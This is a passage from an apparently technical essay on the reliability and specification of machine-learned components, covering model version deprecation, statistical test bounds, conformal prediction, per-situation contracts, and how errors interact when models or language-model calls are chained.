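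Providers mostly promise to warn customers before they retire a version. OpenAI tells customers that software relying on its models "may need occasional updates to keep working", and that it will always notify those affected by email and in its documentation. A name with a date in it, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, refers to a fixed version. Other names point to different versions over time. For example, OpenAI updated "chat-latest", which points to the newest model available to paying ChatGPT users, on October 7, 2026.

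Even the fixed versions are temporary. OpenAI is shutting down the August 2025 versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini on December 11, 2026, 16 months after the date in their names. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asks whether the undated name "gpt-5-mini" will still work after that, and which model it will refer to. Notice periods vary. An OpenAI email copied in the forum post *Deprecation notice* announced shutdowns over the following three to six months, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists six months' notice for a group of audio models.

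Anthropic's *Model deprecations* commits the company to at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. Requests to a retired model fail with an error, and Anthropic advises customers to test a replacement well before the retirement date. The error alerts developers that something has changed, which a moving name does not. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company has also committed to preserving its models' weights, the numbers that training produced. This preserves the old function, but customers may not be able to call it. Developers who need the same version for years can download a model with public weights and run it themselves.

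### A frozen model is a function

Suppose engineers remove all of this variation, so that the model is frozen, nothing samples from its outputs and the arithmetic is always the same. Pai (2025) starts from such a model in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a paper on aviation safety. The model is a deterministic function, so its errors are systematic. Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when their aircraft taxis towards a restricted area, using a learned component that detects No Entry signs in camera images. If the model misses the sign in one image, it will miss it every time it receives exactly that image.

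Engineers can still speak of a failure probability, because they don't know which images will arrive. If f is the model and g is the true function that it should have learned, Pai's definition is the error rate from earlier, written as a sum over inputs:

Pr(failure) = Σₓ 1[f(x) ≠ g(x)] · Pr(x)

The bracketed term is 1 for inputs the model gets wrong and 0 for the rest, so it involves no chance. All the randomness is in Pr(x), the probability that input x occurs. Engineers influence Pr(x) when they set the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which they intend the system to work. They might allow the warning system only in daylight, but they can't choose which images the camera takes in daylight.

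For agents, even telling whether two inputs are the same can be difficult. Hydari and Iqbal point out that an agent's input includes whatever it has retrieved, such as a database record or a web page, and fixing the random seed doesn't keep these from changing. A developer who wants to repeat a run has to record the retrieved content and replay it.

The tax program from earlier behaves similarly. A bug affects certain customers every time, and how often it causes a wrong return depends on who uses the program. Yet Pai notes that the aviation guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for conventional software and instead require a rigorous process for finding and correcting errors. This is reasonable when engineers can compare the code with its requirements, but for a sign detector they have no written rule for g.

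### Repeatable but unspecified

Pai's argument shows that randomness doesn't prevent specification, at least for frozen models that don't sample, but it doesn't provide a specification. The statement "for input x, the component returns f(x)" would be exact, but every mistake the model makes would satisfy it, and a better model would violate it by correcting one of those mistakes. The designer of the next component also couldn't learn from it what a label means without running the model on each picture.

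Qin and colleagues define inference as deterministic if two requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state receive identical scores and tokens at every position that both have reached. They add that this definition doesn't specify functional correctness, since a system could meet it and still compute something other than the intended model.

Repeatability is still useful because it lets a developer reproduce a failure that a user reported and check whether a repair removed it. vLLM's *Batch invariance* lists testing and validation among the benefits for larger systems that use vLLM as a component.

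Randomness is compatible with a complete specification. Some sorting programs choose at random how to divide a list, but they always return it correctly sorted. The earlier combination of a language model and a proof checker can also reach an answer in different ways, but every answer it returns is acceptable.

### Two components with 98% accuracy

The source of the errors matters a great deal to the rest of the system, even when the error rate is the same. Suppose component A always fails on a particular 2% of inputs and never on the others, while component B fails on any input with probability 2%, independently on each call. Both are 98% accurate. Suppose also that the system has a perfect checker, which recognizes every wrong answer, and can try up to three times.

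With A, the second and third tries don't help, so the system still fails on 2% of inputs. With B, the system fails only if all three tries fail, which happens with probability 0.02³ = 0.000008. Out of a million inputs, the system with A fails on about 20,000 and the system with B on about 8.

More generally, let p(x) be the probability that one call fails on input x. An ordinary test estimates the average of p(x). If repeated calls on the same input are independent, the failure rate after three tries is the average of p(x)³. Many real components probably lie between A and B. A component that fails half the time on 4% of inputs, and never on the rest, also has 98% accuracy, and three tries reduce its failure rate to 0.04 × 0.5³ = 0.5%. A component with 98% accuracy can therefore have any failure rate from 0.0008% to 2% after three tries.

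A has only a marginal guarantee, because its 98% is an average over the inputs, while B has a conditional guarantee, because it is right with probability 98% on any given input. A test that calls each component once per input can't distinguish them, so engineers need to run the same inputs repeatedly, often enough to estimate the failure rate on each.

Even without a checker, B would be safer if the system took a majority vote over three calls. B's failure rate would fall to about 0.12%, while A's would stay at 2%.

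Developers might fix B's seed so that it always gives the same answer to the same input. B would then fail every time on roughly 2% of inputs, just as A does, and retries with that seed would stop helping. But the developers could reproduce each failure and perhaps write a special rule for it. Retrying A can help only if something changes between tries. For example, they could call a different model, which would help only on inputs where that model doesn't fail too.

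## What test results can guarantee

In the comparison of A and B, both components had a known accuracy of 98%. Engineers normally estimate accuracy from a limited number of test inputs, and a component can score well partly by luck. Statistical bounds limit how much luck can affect the score, so a contract can include a guarantee based on it. That guarantee applies only to average performance and depends on conditions that are easy to break.

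### From a score to a bound

Suppose engineers test a frozen component on n inputs that they draw at random from the distribution it will meet in use. It fails on a share R̂ of them, while its true failure rate over the whole distribution is R. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that the test makes the component look better than it is by ε or more:

Pr(R ≥ R̂ + ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

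The engineers choose a small probability δ of being misled in this way, set the right side equal to δ and solve for n:

n = −ln δ / (2ε²)

With ε = δ = 0.01, this gives 4.605 / 0.0002, or 23,026 inputs. If the component fails on 5% of them, the engineers can claim with 99% confidence that its true failure rate is below 6%. The 99% confidence means that if many teams ran such tests, at most about one in a hundred would get a limit that is too low. The model's size doesn't matter, because the calculation uses only the number of failures.

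Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues call a claim of this kind a statistical guarantee in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023). It is weaker than a deterministic guarantee, which rules out failures. But they consider deterministic guarantees infeasible in practice for learned components in safety-critical systems, because the environment is too uncertain.

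Hoeffding's bound is expensive for rare failures. To pin down a rate to within 0.001 at 95% confidence, engineers need about 1.5 million inputs. If the component never fails in the test, a simpler calculation needs far fewer. A component with failure rate p gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At confidence c, a clean test therefore rules out every failure rate above

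1 − (1 − c)^(1/n)

According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 10 takes 29 trials with no failures. A rate below 1 in 100 takes 299, and a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995. The number of trials needed to show a rate below p is roughly 3/p, so a rate below 1 in a million takes about 3 million.

*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) applies this rule to a program that uses language models to translate written descriptions into a formal notation for engineering designs. The program revises each translation until a checker finds no errors. All 604 trials succeeded, so the failure rate is below about 0.5% with 95% confidence. The trials used four models, and the bound applies only to that mix. If each model handled a quarter of the trials, one of them could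 have a failure rate of nearly 2%.

A test that allows no failures is also hard to pass. A component that fails once in 2,000 trials, half the allowed rate of 1 in 1,000, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. Engineers can plan a longer test of about 4,700 trials that allows one failure. They have to choose the longer test before they start, because a team that keeps adding trials until the result looks good will pass too many bad components.

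Some methods let testers look at the results during the test. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bounds the chance that the next input will cause a failure nobody has seen yet. The bound is valid throughout, so testers can stop as soon as it drops below their threshold.

### How the conditions fail

These bounds require independent draws. Neighbouring video frames are not independent because they show almost the same scene. At 30 frames per second, 3,000 frames cover 100 seconds of driving, and handling all of them correctly is much weaker evidence than handling 3,000 separate scenes correctly. Component A always gives the same answer to the same input, so repeating an input adds no evidence.

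The test inputs must also come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes modelling how likely the conditions in the operational design domain are and drawing test cases from that model. A company's existing test cases often follow some other distribution. The choice of distribution can matter a lot. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses Hoeffding's bound for contracts that limit a vision system's errors. Its system for landing aircraft stayed within the limits on 92.4% of the sampled inputs, but on 98.6% of the inputs from simulated landings. Here the sampled inputs understated how well the system did in the simulated landings, but a shift towards harder inputs would have made the bound too optimistic.

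Finally, the component must stay the same. The count of clean trials restarts from zero when a provider replaces the model, as in the upgrade from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, or when a team repairs it. If a model first fails on trial 2,000 and the retrained model then passes 1,000 trials, the team has 1,000 clean trials for the new model, not 2,999.

Engineers often test several models and keep the best, whose score is then partly luck. They can correct for this by dividing δ by the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates, the number of inputs required rises only from 23,026 to 57,565. The correction doesn't cover a team that keeps adjusting a model in response to its test failures, so that team needs fresh inputs for the final test.

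### Conformal prediction

An error rate measures how often a component is wrong, but the component that uses its output still gets a single answer with no sign of how far off it might be. Conformal prediction replaces that answer with a range of values, or a set of labels, that contains the right answer with a chosen probability.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, use the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. In the simplest version of the method, engineers train a model μ on some past patients and then apply it to n others, the calibration set. For each of these they record the error

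Rᵢ = |Yᵢ − μ(Xᵢ)|

where Xᵢ is the patient's data, such as age and symptoms, and Yᵢ is the actual drop in blood pressure. They sort the errors and take q, the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest, where α is the share of misses they will accept. For a new patient with data x, the method returns the interval

C(x) = [μ(x) − q, μ(x) + q]

With 99 calibration patients and α = 0.05, q is the 95th smallest error. If q is 6 mmHg and the model predicts a drop of 12, the doctor tells the patient to expect a drop of 6 to 18.

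The guarantee comes from a symmetry. If the new patient comes from the same population as the calibration patients, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 errors are ranked. The interval misses only if the new error takes one of the top five places, so it succeeds with probability 95%. In general,

1 − α ≤ Pr(Y ∈ C(X)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The upper limit requires that no two errors are equal, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains. Neither limit depends on how good the model is. A poor model makes large errors, so q is large and the intervals are wide, but they still contain the right answer 95% of the time.

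The symmetry argument depends on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration patients and the new patient wouldn't change the probabilities. *CLEAR* (2025), a paper on estimating uncertainty, warns that conformal methods can fail badly when the mix of inputs shifts, even if the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. Calibrating on older data to predict newer cases can also break exchangeability.

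The 95% is also an average over possible calibration sets, whereas a real product is usually calibrated once. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality to show that, for a single calibration set of n examples, the chance that coverage falls more than γ below the target of 1 − α is at most exp(−2nγ²). To be 99% sure that coverage is at most one percentage point below the target, engineers again need 23,026 examples.

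### Why tests can't cover each input

The conformal guarantee is marginal. Barber and colleagues point out that the doctor's intervals could be right for 95% of patients overall and wrong for every patient under 25. If those patients are 5% of the total and everyone else's interval is right, the average is exactly 95%. A young patient would want a conditional guarantee:

Pr(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for almost every x

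The designers of other components often need a guarantee about the current input too. Bensalem and colleagues consider an average over all inputs sufficient for reasoning about a system only if the component's failures are unrelated to those of other components.

Tests alone can't provide a useful guarantee for each individual input. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem, due to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman, about conditional coverage, which requires a method's prediction intervals to contain the true output with at least a chosen probability at each input x. A method that achieves this for every possible distribution of the data must return intervals of infinite average length at almost every x, except for values of x that have a positive probability of occurring exactly. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) reaches a similar limit with a different argument.

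This is because detailed inputs almost never repeat. If no calibration patient has exactly the data x, only an assumption can connect x to patients with similar data. Without one, people with data x could respond to the drug in any way, and the calibration set would look the same. An interval that is valid for every possible pattern of responses has to include nearly every value. One method that satisfies the condition ignores the data, returning the whole number line 95% of the time and an empty set otherwise.

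Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least a share g of the population. A crude way to meet it is to use intervals wide enough to miss at most αg of all patients, where α is the miss rate allowed within each group. A group with share g then can't have a miss rate above α, even if every miss falls inside that group. With α = 0.05 and g = 0.1, this requires 99.5% coverage overall, which makes the intervals much wider.

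Their main theorem shows that no method can do essentially better. Let L(1 − α) be the shortest average length with which someone who knew the distribution could reach a marginal coverage of 1 − α. If no single input has a positive probability, any method that meets the group requirement for every distribution has

average length ≥ inf over c in [0, 1] of (1 − α)/(1 − cα) · L(1 − cαg)

With c = 1, the right side is L(1 − αg), the best length the crude solution can achieve. Smaller values of c describe variants that sometimes return an empty set on purpose. The difficulty comes from the word "every", because the requirement includes groups that nobody has described, such as an arbitrary collection of patients who happen to respond badly.

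Engineers can assume, for example, that similar inputs lead to similar errors. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) analyzes this approach for inputs with few dimensions. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the error in conditional coverage shrinks like n^(−s/(2s + d)), where n is the number of data points, s measures smoothness and d is the number of dimensions. If s is 1, halving the error takes about 8 times as much data with one dimension and about 4,096 times as much with ten. A camera image has thousands of dimensions or more, so the assumption helps little unless engineers first reduce the image to a few relevant features.

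Colombo shows that a marginal guarantee of 1 − α coverage implies coverage of at least 1 − α/g for at least a share 1 − g of inputs. With α = 0.05 and g = 0.1, at least 90% of inputs have at least 50% coverage. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the coverage bound falls as g shrinks, reaching zero at g = 0.05. The bound also doesn't identify which inputs are badly covered.

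The bound improves if coverage varies little between inputs. Colombo estimated a variance of 0.007 for the basic method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. If that estimate is right, 90% of inputs have at least about 70% coverage, before correcting for the calibration sample. But estimating the variance reliably again requires further assumptions.

### One contract per situation

Designers want to know how well a detector works at night or in heavy rain, and tests can measure that. They seldom need a guarantee for one exact image. Barber and colleagues note that conformal prediction can guarantee 95% coverage within each of a fixed list of groups, such as men under 25 and men from 25 to 35. Each group needs enough calibration data of its own.

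The list of groups a guarantee covers can't be too rich. Suppose it includes every group made up of the images within some distance of a given image. Barber and colleagues prove, for a slightly stronger form of the guarantee, that covering these groups is no easier than covering all groups when the inputs have at least 2n + 1 dimensions, where n is the number of calibration images. A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has about 3.1 million dimensions, so even 1.5 million calibration images would be too few.

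In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) base contracts on fixed groups. Their method, from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems and the Technical University of Munich, first divides the operational design domain into situations. For example, rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night give eight situations. The component has a separate contract for each situation. The contract's assumption is a belief about which situation the system is in, and its guarantee is a belief about how often the component behaves safely in that situation.

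Engineers update the guarantees as evidence arrives, for instance from a component that runs in a car without controlling it. If it succeeds r times and fails s times in a situation, the standard settings give

estimated success rate = (r + 1)/(r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

This is Bayesian updating that starts by treating every success rate as equally plausible. If the system can't tell which situation it is in, and gives one a probability of 80% and another 20%, a failure adds 0.8 to the first situation's failure count and 0.2 to the second's.

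Herd and colleagues first checked the method on simulated data, where it recovered the failure rates they had set. They then applied it to YOLOv12, an object detector, using a public collection of driving pictures. They counted each person in a picture as one trial, in which the detector either found or missed that person.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated share found | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
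| All pictures pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

Despite its apparent precision, the pooled rate would badly mislead the designer of a braking system that has to work in fog. The foggy estimate is rough because it comes from only 22 trials. The same Bayesian model gives it a 95% range of about 10% to 44%, still well below the pooled rate. Even that range may be too narrow, since several of the 22 people could have been in the same picture.

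When Herd and colleagues weighted the detection rate in each situation by how often that situation occurred, the average was again 65.3%, but its uncertainty was 21 times that of the pooled estimate. The pooled calculation leaves out the uncertainty about the rare situations and how often they occur. Separate rates also help when the mix of conditions changes. If a fleet met 90% of its pedestrians in clear daylight and 10% in fog at dawn or dusk, it could expect to detect 0.9 × 65.0% + 0.1 × 25.0% = 61.0% of them, provided the rate within each situation stayed the same.

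When data are scarce, the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption. The collection had only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The formula still gives an estimated success rate of one third, which comes entirely from the starting assumption. The high uncertainty, 0.667, is a warning, but a designer who read only the estimate would be badly misinformed.

The number of situations also grows quickly as conditions are added. Ten conditions with three values each make 59,049 situations, and showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 in every one would take about 177 million trials without a failure. Engineers therefore have to merge situations, which again hides differences between them. Herd and colleagues mention that failures may cluster among people in dark clothing at night. Their method also gives old evidence as much weight as new, so its estimates can be too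 confident if performance drifts, and it can't cover situations that nobody listed.

Herd and colleagues suggest that a perception component's guarantee could serve as evidence for the assumption of the car's route-planning component. However, they tested only single components and left composition, including how to combine several components' rates, to future work.

### From a safety objective to a model's error rate

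Besides measuring a component to find what they can guarantee, engineers need to know what guarantee the system requires. Pai derives this requirement for the aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. Aviation authorities set a safety objective for each kind of failure, which is an upper limit on its average probability. The limit is stricter for failures with more serious effects. For a minor failure such as a missing warning, it is one per thousand flight hours.

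Engineers use a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes, to divide this allowance among the parts of the system. In Pai's case, the probability that the sign-detecting component fails to confirm a sign must be at most 2 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 5,000, each time the aircraft taxis.

The component doesn't rely on one image. It takes 12 images as the aircraft approaches and confirms a sign if the model detects it in at least 6 of them. The component therefore fails if the model misses the sign in 7 or more. If each image has the same miss probability p and the misses are independent, the failure probability is

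Pr(failure) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. This reaches the limit of 1 in 5,000 when p is about 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement for the model at 10%, which would bring the failure probability down to about 1 in 20,000. A demanding safety objective has become an error rate that ordinary image models can plausibly reach.

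To choose the size of the test, Pai sets the margin ε to 0.012, half the gap between 10% and 12.4%, and δ to 0.001. The two-sided version of Hoeffding's bound, which covers errors in both directions, then requires 26,393 independent images.

The weak point is the assumption that misses are independent. The 12 images show the same sign from the same camera within seconds, so whatever causes one miss will often cause the next. Pai accepts this and argues that the assumption is good enough for setting requirements but not for verifying that the component meets them.

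Suppose 1% of signs are so weathered that the model always misses them, and it misses the others in 9% of images. Its average miss rate is 9.9%, which satisfies the 10% requirement. But it never confirms a weathered sign, so the component fails on at least 1% of approaches, 50 times the limit of 1 in 5,000. The 10% requirement can guide training, but verification has to use whole approaches. Showing directly, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below the limit would take about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure.

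## How errors interact when learned components are joined

In Pai's warning system, one model made related mistakes on successive images of the same sign. Joining several models adds another difficulty, because each model's input includes the mistakes of the previous ones. Engineers can measure every component on its own test set and still not know how good the whole system is, or which part to improve first.

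### A caption from three models

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), Nushi, Kamar and colleagues studied a system that captioned photographs. A visual detector with a 1,000-word vocabulary listed words that seemed to fit the photograph and gave each a score. A small statistical language model turned these words into 500 likely captions without seeing the photograph. A reranker then compared the captions with the photograph and picked the best match.

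One photograph with no blender in it got the caption "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector had listed "blender" with a low score of 0.57, and the language model had used the word in an implausible sentence. The reranker chose that sentence even though, as Kästner and colleagues note, it ranked only 108th out of 500.

Nushi and colleagues conclude that nobody can separate the three errors. In the tax program, a developer could find the faulty function by checking each one against the tax code. But there is no rule for how high a detector may score an object that might not be a blender, or how odd a caption the language model may pass to the reranker, which can still reject it.

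Another photograph showed a teddy bear wearing glasses, and a keyboard. The detector wrongly listed "computer", and the caption placed the bear on top of a computer. When the researchers corrected the detector's list, the new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear. The language model had assigned a low probability to a bear with glasses, so it added a person. Fixing a bug in the tax program can also make a result worse, but only by exposing a second bug. It is less clear whether the language model has a bug, because the wearer of glasses is a person in most captions, so the model did roughly what its training rewarded.

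To see which changes would improve the whole system, Nushi and colleagues paid online workers to correct one component's output. They then ran the rest of the system on the corrected output, and workers rated the final captions for 1,000 photographs.

| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
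| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers expected the detector to matter more than the reranker. The three corrections gained 27.5 points in total when made separately and 29.1 when made together, so on average the gains nearly added up. The corrections still interacted in some cases. Correcting only the objects in the detector's list raised the share of satisfactory captions to 69.1%, but correcting the activities as well lowered it to 68.0%. Given a correct verb, the language model sometimes produced captions such as "A woman holding an office". The drop of 11 captions in 1,000 could be partly noise in the ratings.

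The designers couldn't have derived this table from the components' own scores. They had to run the whole system with each correction, which cost up to \$1,850. The corrections were also nearly perfect, so an improvement that engineers can build might behave differently.

A single model can now caption a photograph directly, but many systems still join several models. Kästner and colleagues mention Baidu's self-driving system, Apollo, which had 18 models.

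### Improvements that make the system worse

The language model in the captioning system had not been trained on the corrected word lists, so retraining it might have prevented the worse caption. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, show that retraining isn't always enough. Suppose a downstream model w receives the outputs of an upstream model v. Engineers replace v with a better model v′, then retrain w on the new outputs to get w′. The improvement is self-defeating if

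loss(v′) < loss(v) but loss(w′) > loss(w)

where each loss measures errors on that model's own fixed test. With several downstream models, it is enough that one of them gets worse.

To explain how this can happen, Wu and colleagues split the downstream model's excess error into three parts. Let L(w, v) be the expected loss of w when it receives v's outputs, and L* the lowest loss that any model could achieve on the task. Let b be the best possible downstream model for v's outputs, and h the best one of the kind that the engineers are willing to train, such as a linear classifier. Then

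L(w, v) − L* = [L(b, v) − L*] + [L(h, v) − L(b, v)] + [L(w, v) − L(h, v)]

The first bracket is the upstream error, which comes from v's outputs being unsuitable for the downstream task. For example, v might learn to produce descriptions of pictures that separate cats from dogs, while w uses these descriptions to tell dog breeds apart. An update that makes v better at separating cats from dogs could give all dogs nearly the same description, leaving w with little information about breed.

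The second bracket is the approximation error, which arises because w is too simple a kind of model. Suppose v places each example at a point in a plane, and w separates two classes with a straight line. If v′ places the points more accurately, the true boundary between the classes may be curved, so that no straight line fits it well.

The third is estimation error, which comes from limited training data. In one of Wu and colleagues' illustrations, w can draw curved boundaries but has only six training examples. After the upstream improvement, the best boundary is more complicated, and six examples are too few for w to learn it.

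If the downstream model w receives outputs from two upstream models, part of the upstream error is a compatibility error, which arises when one upstream model complements the other poorly. Suppose two pedestrian detectors never give false alarms. Out of 100 pedestrians, one finds 80 and the other finds 90, including all 20 that the first one missed. Together they find all 100. If engineers replace the first detector with a better one that finds the same 90 as the second, the system finds only 90. Retraining w can't recover the other ten, because neither detector now reports them.

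Wu and colleagues also produced self-defeating improvements in a system that detects cars and pedestrians with two cameras side by side. The upstream model estimates disparity, which is how far each point shifts between the left and right pictures. Nearby objects shift more, and

depth = C / disparity

for a constant C that depends on the cameras. If C is 400, a disparity of 40 means a depth of 10 metres, and an error of 1 in the disparity changes this by about a quarter of a metre. For an object 40 metres away the disparity is 10, and the same error changes the depth by about 4 metres.

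The old upstream model minimized errors in depth, so it concentrated on distant points. The new one minimized errors in disparity, and its average disparity error was lower (1.21 versus 1.28). The researchers trained two kinds of detector on each model's outputs and scored them by average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms.

| Task and detector | Old disparity model | New disparity model | Perfect disparities |
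|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Perfect disparities would have greatly improved every detector, but this partial improvement made three of the four worse. For cars, the likely cause is a higher upstream error, because the new model was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond, where most of the cars were. The drops for cars are only about one point, and the table has a single score for each combination, so chance in training may explain some of them.

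The pedestrian test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new disparities were better, yet the Point-RCNN score fell by almost 7 points. Wu and colleagues suspected that the detector had learned pedestrians' shape poorly from distant examples, which the new model made noisier. When they trained the detectors only on nearby pedestrians, the new disparity model gave better results than the old one with both detectors. However, Point-RCNN then scored 34.20, about the same as the 34.42 it had scored before the disparity model and training data were changed.

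Wu and colleagues suggest that a tighter interface could reduce such effects. For example, engineers could calibrate a classifier so that answers with a score of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time, both before and after an update. The scores passed to the next component would then keep the same meaning.

### Tests that miss the connections

Developers may rarely test such connections. One example is Rasa, the open-source dialogue system described earlier. Cao and colleagues counted 29 components in it, 15 of them learned. A developer picks a combination of these components for each chatbot. The researchers found 43 patterns of interaction, such as a rule that checks the output of an intent classifier. When they filled in the particular components, they got 230 instances of these patterns.

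Rasa's 461 tests run 93.2% of the statements in its code, compared with 21.5% in an earlier study of Apollo. But they cover only 30 of the 199 interaction instances that Cao and colleagues could check. They miss all 50 instances in which one component checks whether another's output is reliable, and all 18 in which a component chooses between several others' outputs.

Statement coverage can be high despite this, because one test can run every line of a classifier and another can run every line of the rule that checks it, even if no test runs the two together. Only 65 of the tests combine a component with the ones that supply its input. None of these 65 are among the 165 tests for choosing the next action, because the developers wrote the user's intent into those tests by hand.

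One of the untested checks treats a message as not understood if the classifier's top score is too low or its top two scores are too close. These thresholds make sense only if scores mean roughly the same thing for every classifier. If a team installed a more accurate classifier that gave high scores even to its wrong answers, the check would stop catching those errors, but separate tests of the classifier and the check could all still pass.

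Tests of combined components also seem unusually good at finding bugs. When Cao and colleagues planted faults in Rasa's code, 44.6% of these tests caught at least three quarters of the faults in the code they ran, compared with about 25% of tests of individual methods and 20% of tests of single components. But writing more of these tests requires knowing which components interact, and Cao and colleagues found one dependency that the documentation didn't mention. Rasa is only one system, and others may have better tests.

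### What a message leaves out

In a chain of language-model calls, the final answer can be wrong even if every call does what its prompt asks. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measures how much accuracy such chains lose because of what the stages pass to each other. In the paper's main pipeline, the same model handles four stages in turn. The first stage lists the quantities in a mathematics problem and what must be found, and the last gives the answer.

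The researchers ran each pipeline in two versions with the same prompts. In the strict version, each later stage receives only the previous stage's message. In the full version, it also receives the original problem. They call the difference in accuracy the decomposition tax. The largest tax was for Google's Gemma 3 12B on 200 problems from the MATH-500 benchmark. The model solved 15.0% in the strict version and 55.5% in the full version, a tax of 40.5 percentage points. Given the whole problem in a single call, it solved 79.5%.

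The full version has longer prompts, and the added length might help by itself. To test this, the researchers gave three models the problem with all but at most one word replaced by blanks. Accuracy fell by 1, 0.5 and 1 points, so the benefit seems to come from the problem's content. They ran this test only on the GSM-Hard benchmark, not on MATH-500, where they found the largest tax.

A single instruction made a large difference. In a three-stage pipeline, the researchers varied what one stage had to pass on and whether it wrote prose or a list. Gemma 3 12B paid these taxes on MATH-500, in percentage points:

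| What the stage must pass on | Prose | List |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities, the question and the relationships between quantities | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities and the question only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

Suppose that in a problem, Ben has 12 apples and Ann has 3 fewer. A list with "12 apples", "3 apples" and "How many does Ann have?" follows the instruction, but it doesn't show the next stage whether to add or subtract. The list would still meet a specification for the first stage alone, because that specification lacks the interaction semantics, a statement of what the next stage may rely on. Asking for the relationships in a list reduced the tax for all nine models that the researchers tested this way on MATH-500, and for three of four on GSM-Hard.

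The alternative is to show a stage the original problem again. In a pipeline where only one message left out information, this worked better at the stage after that message than at the stage before it, for all seven models on both benchmarks. On MATH-500, showing the problem to the earlier stage was slightly worse than doing nothing. Bu and colleagues also proposed a general rule for predicting which stages would lose accuracy, but it failed when they tested predictions they had fixed in advance. They now recommend measuring one stage at a time.

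Even the full version usually did worse than a single call. With the four-stage pipeline, it beat the single call in only 17 of 104 comparisons. For these problems, developers would mostly have done better not to split the work.

The results come from 21 open models with 1 to 24 billion parameters, and larger models may pass on useful details without being told to. A newer model doesn't necessarily avoid the problem, though. Gemma 4 12B solved 86.5% of the problems in a single call but still had a tax of 37.0 points. The strict version is also harsher than many real pipelines, which keep earlier messages. Both benchmarks are mathematical, and on a simple letter task the tax was smaller in all four comparisons, though these involved only two models.

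### Tasks that share a prompt

Developers can avoid lossy messages by doing all the work in one model call, but this can also cause errors. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all three separate attempts and put several of them, unchanged, into one prompt. The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 fell by about 7 percentage points when the prompt contained ten questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

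The researchers measured accuracy per question, so the result isn't explained by ten answers being less likely to be all correct than one. Lucky selection doesn't explain it either, because they compared the result with fresh attempts at each question alone. The prompts were also well within the models' limits on text length.

The likely cause is that models think less about each question when there are more of them. If T(k) is the number of reasoning tokens that a model spends on one question in a prompt with k questions, Li and colleagues found that, approximately,

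T(k)/T(1) = kᵐ

The exponent m varied widely between models and datasets, with a median of −0.54. At that value, a question in a group of ten gets about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone. Models can still answer easy questions with less reasoning, but they often fail on questions that need long reasoning. On two datasets that need little reasoning, accuracy didn't fall. Reasoning tokens per question were measured only for open models, so this explanation is less certain for Claude Opus 5.

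For a given model, largely the same questions failed at different group sizes (correlation 0.81). Between models, the average correlation was only 0.24, so a list of fragile tasks may be of little use after a model upgrade.

In contract terms, testing a model on one question at a time supports a guarantee only under the assumption that the prompt contains nothing else. When that assumption failed, the drop in accuracy was often small. The researchers put all the GPQA-Diamond questions into random groups of six, including questions the model sometimes got wrong when asked alone. Claude Opus 5 lost only 0.9 points, while R1 Qwen 7B, a much smaller model, lost 25.5.

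These experiments used independent questions from the same dataset, not steps that depend on each other. Still, Li and colleagues suggest having agents pass reasoning-heavy steps to subagents that start with an empty context. This adds a message between components, which can leave out information the subagent needs. Bu and colleagues' results suggest including the original request with the step.

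### Surprises in ordinary software

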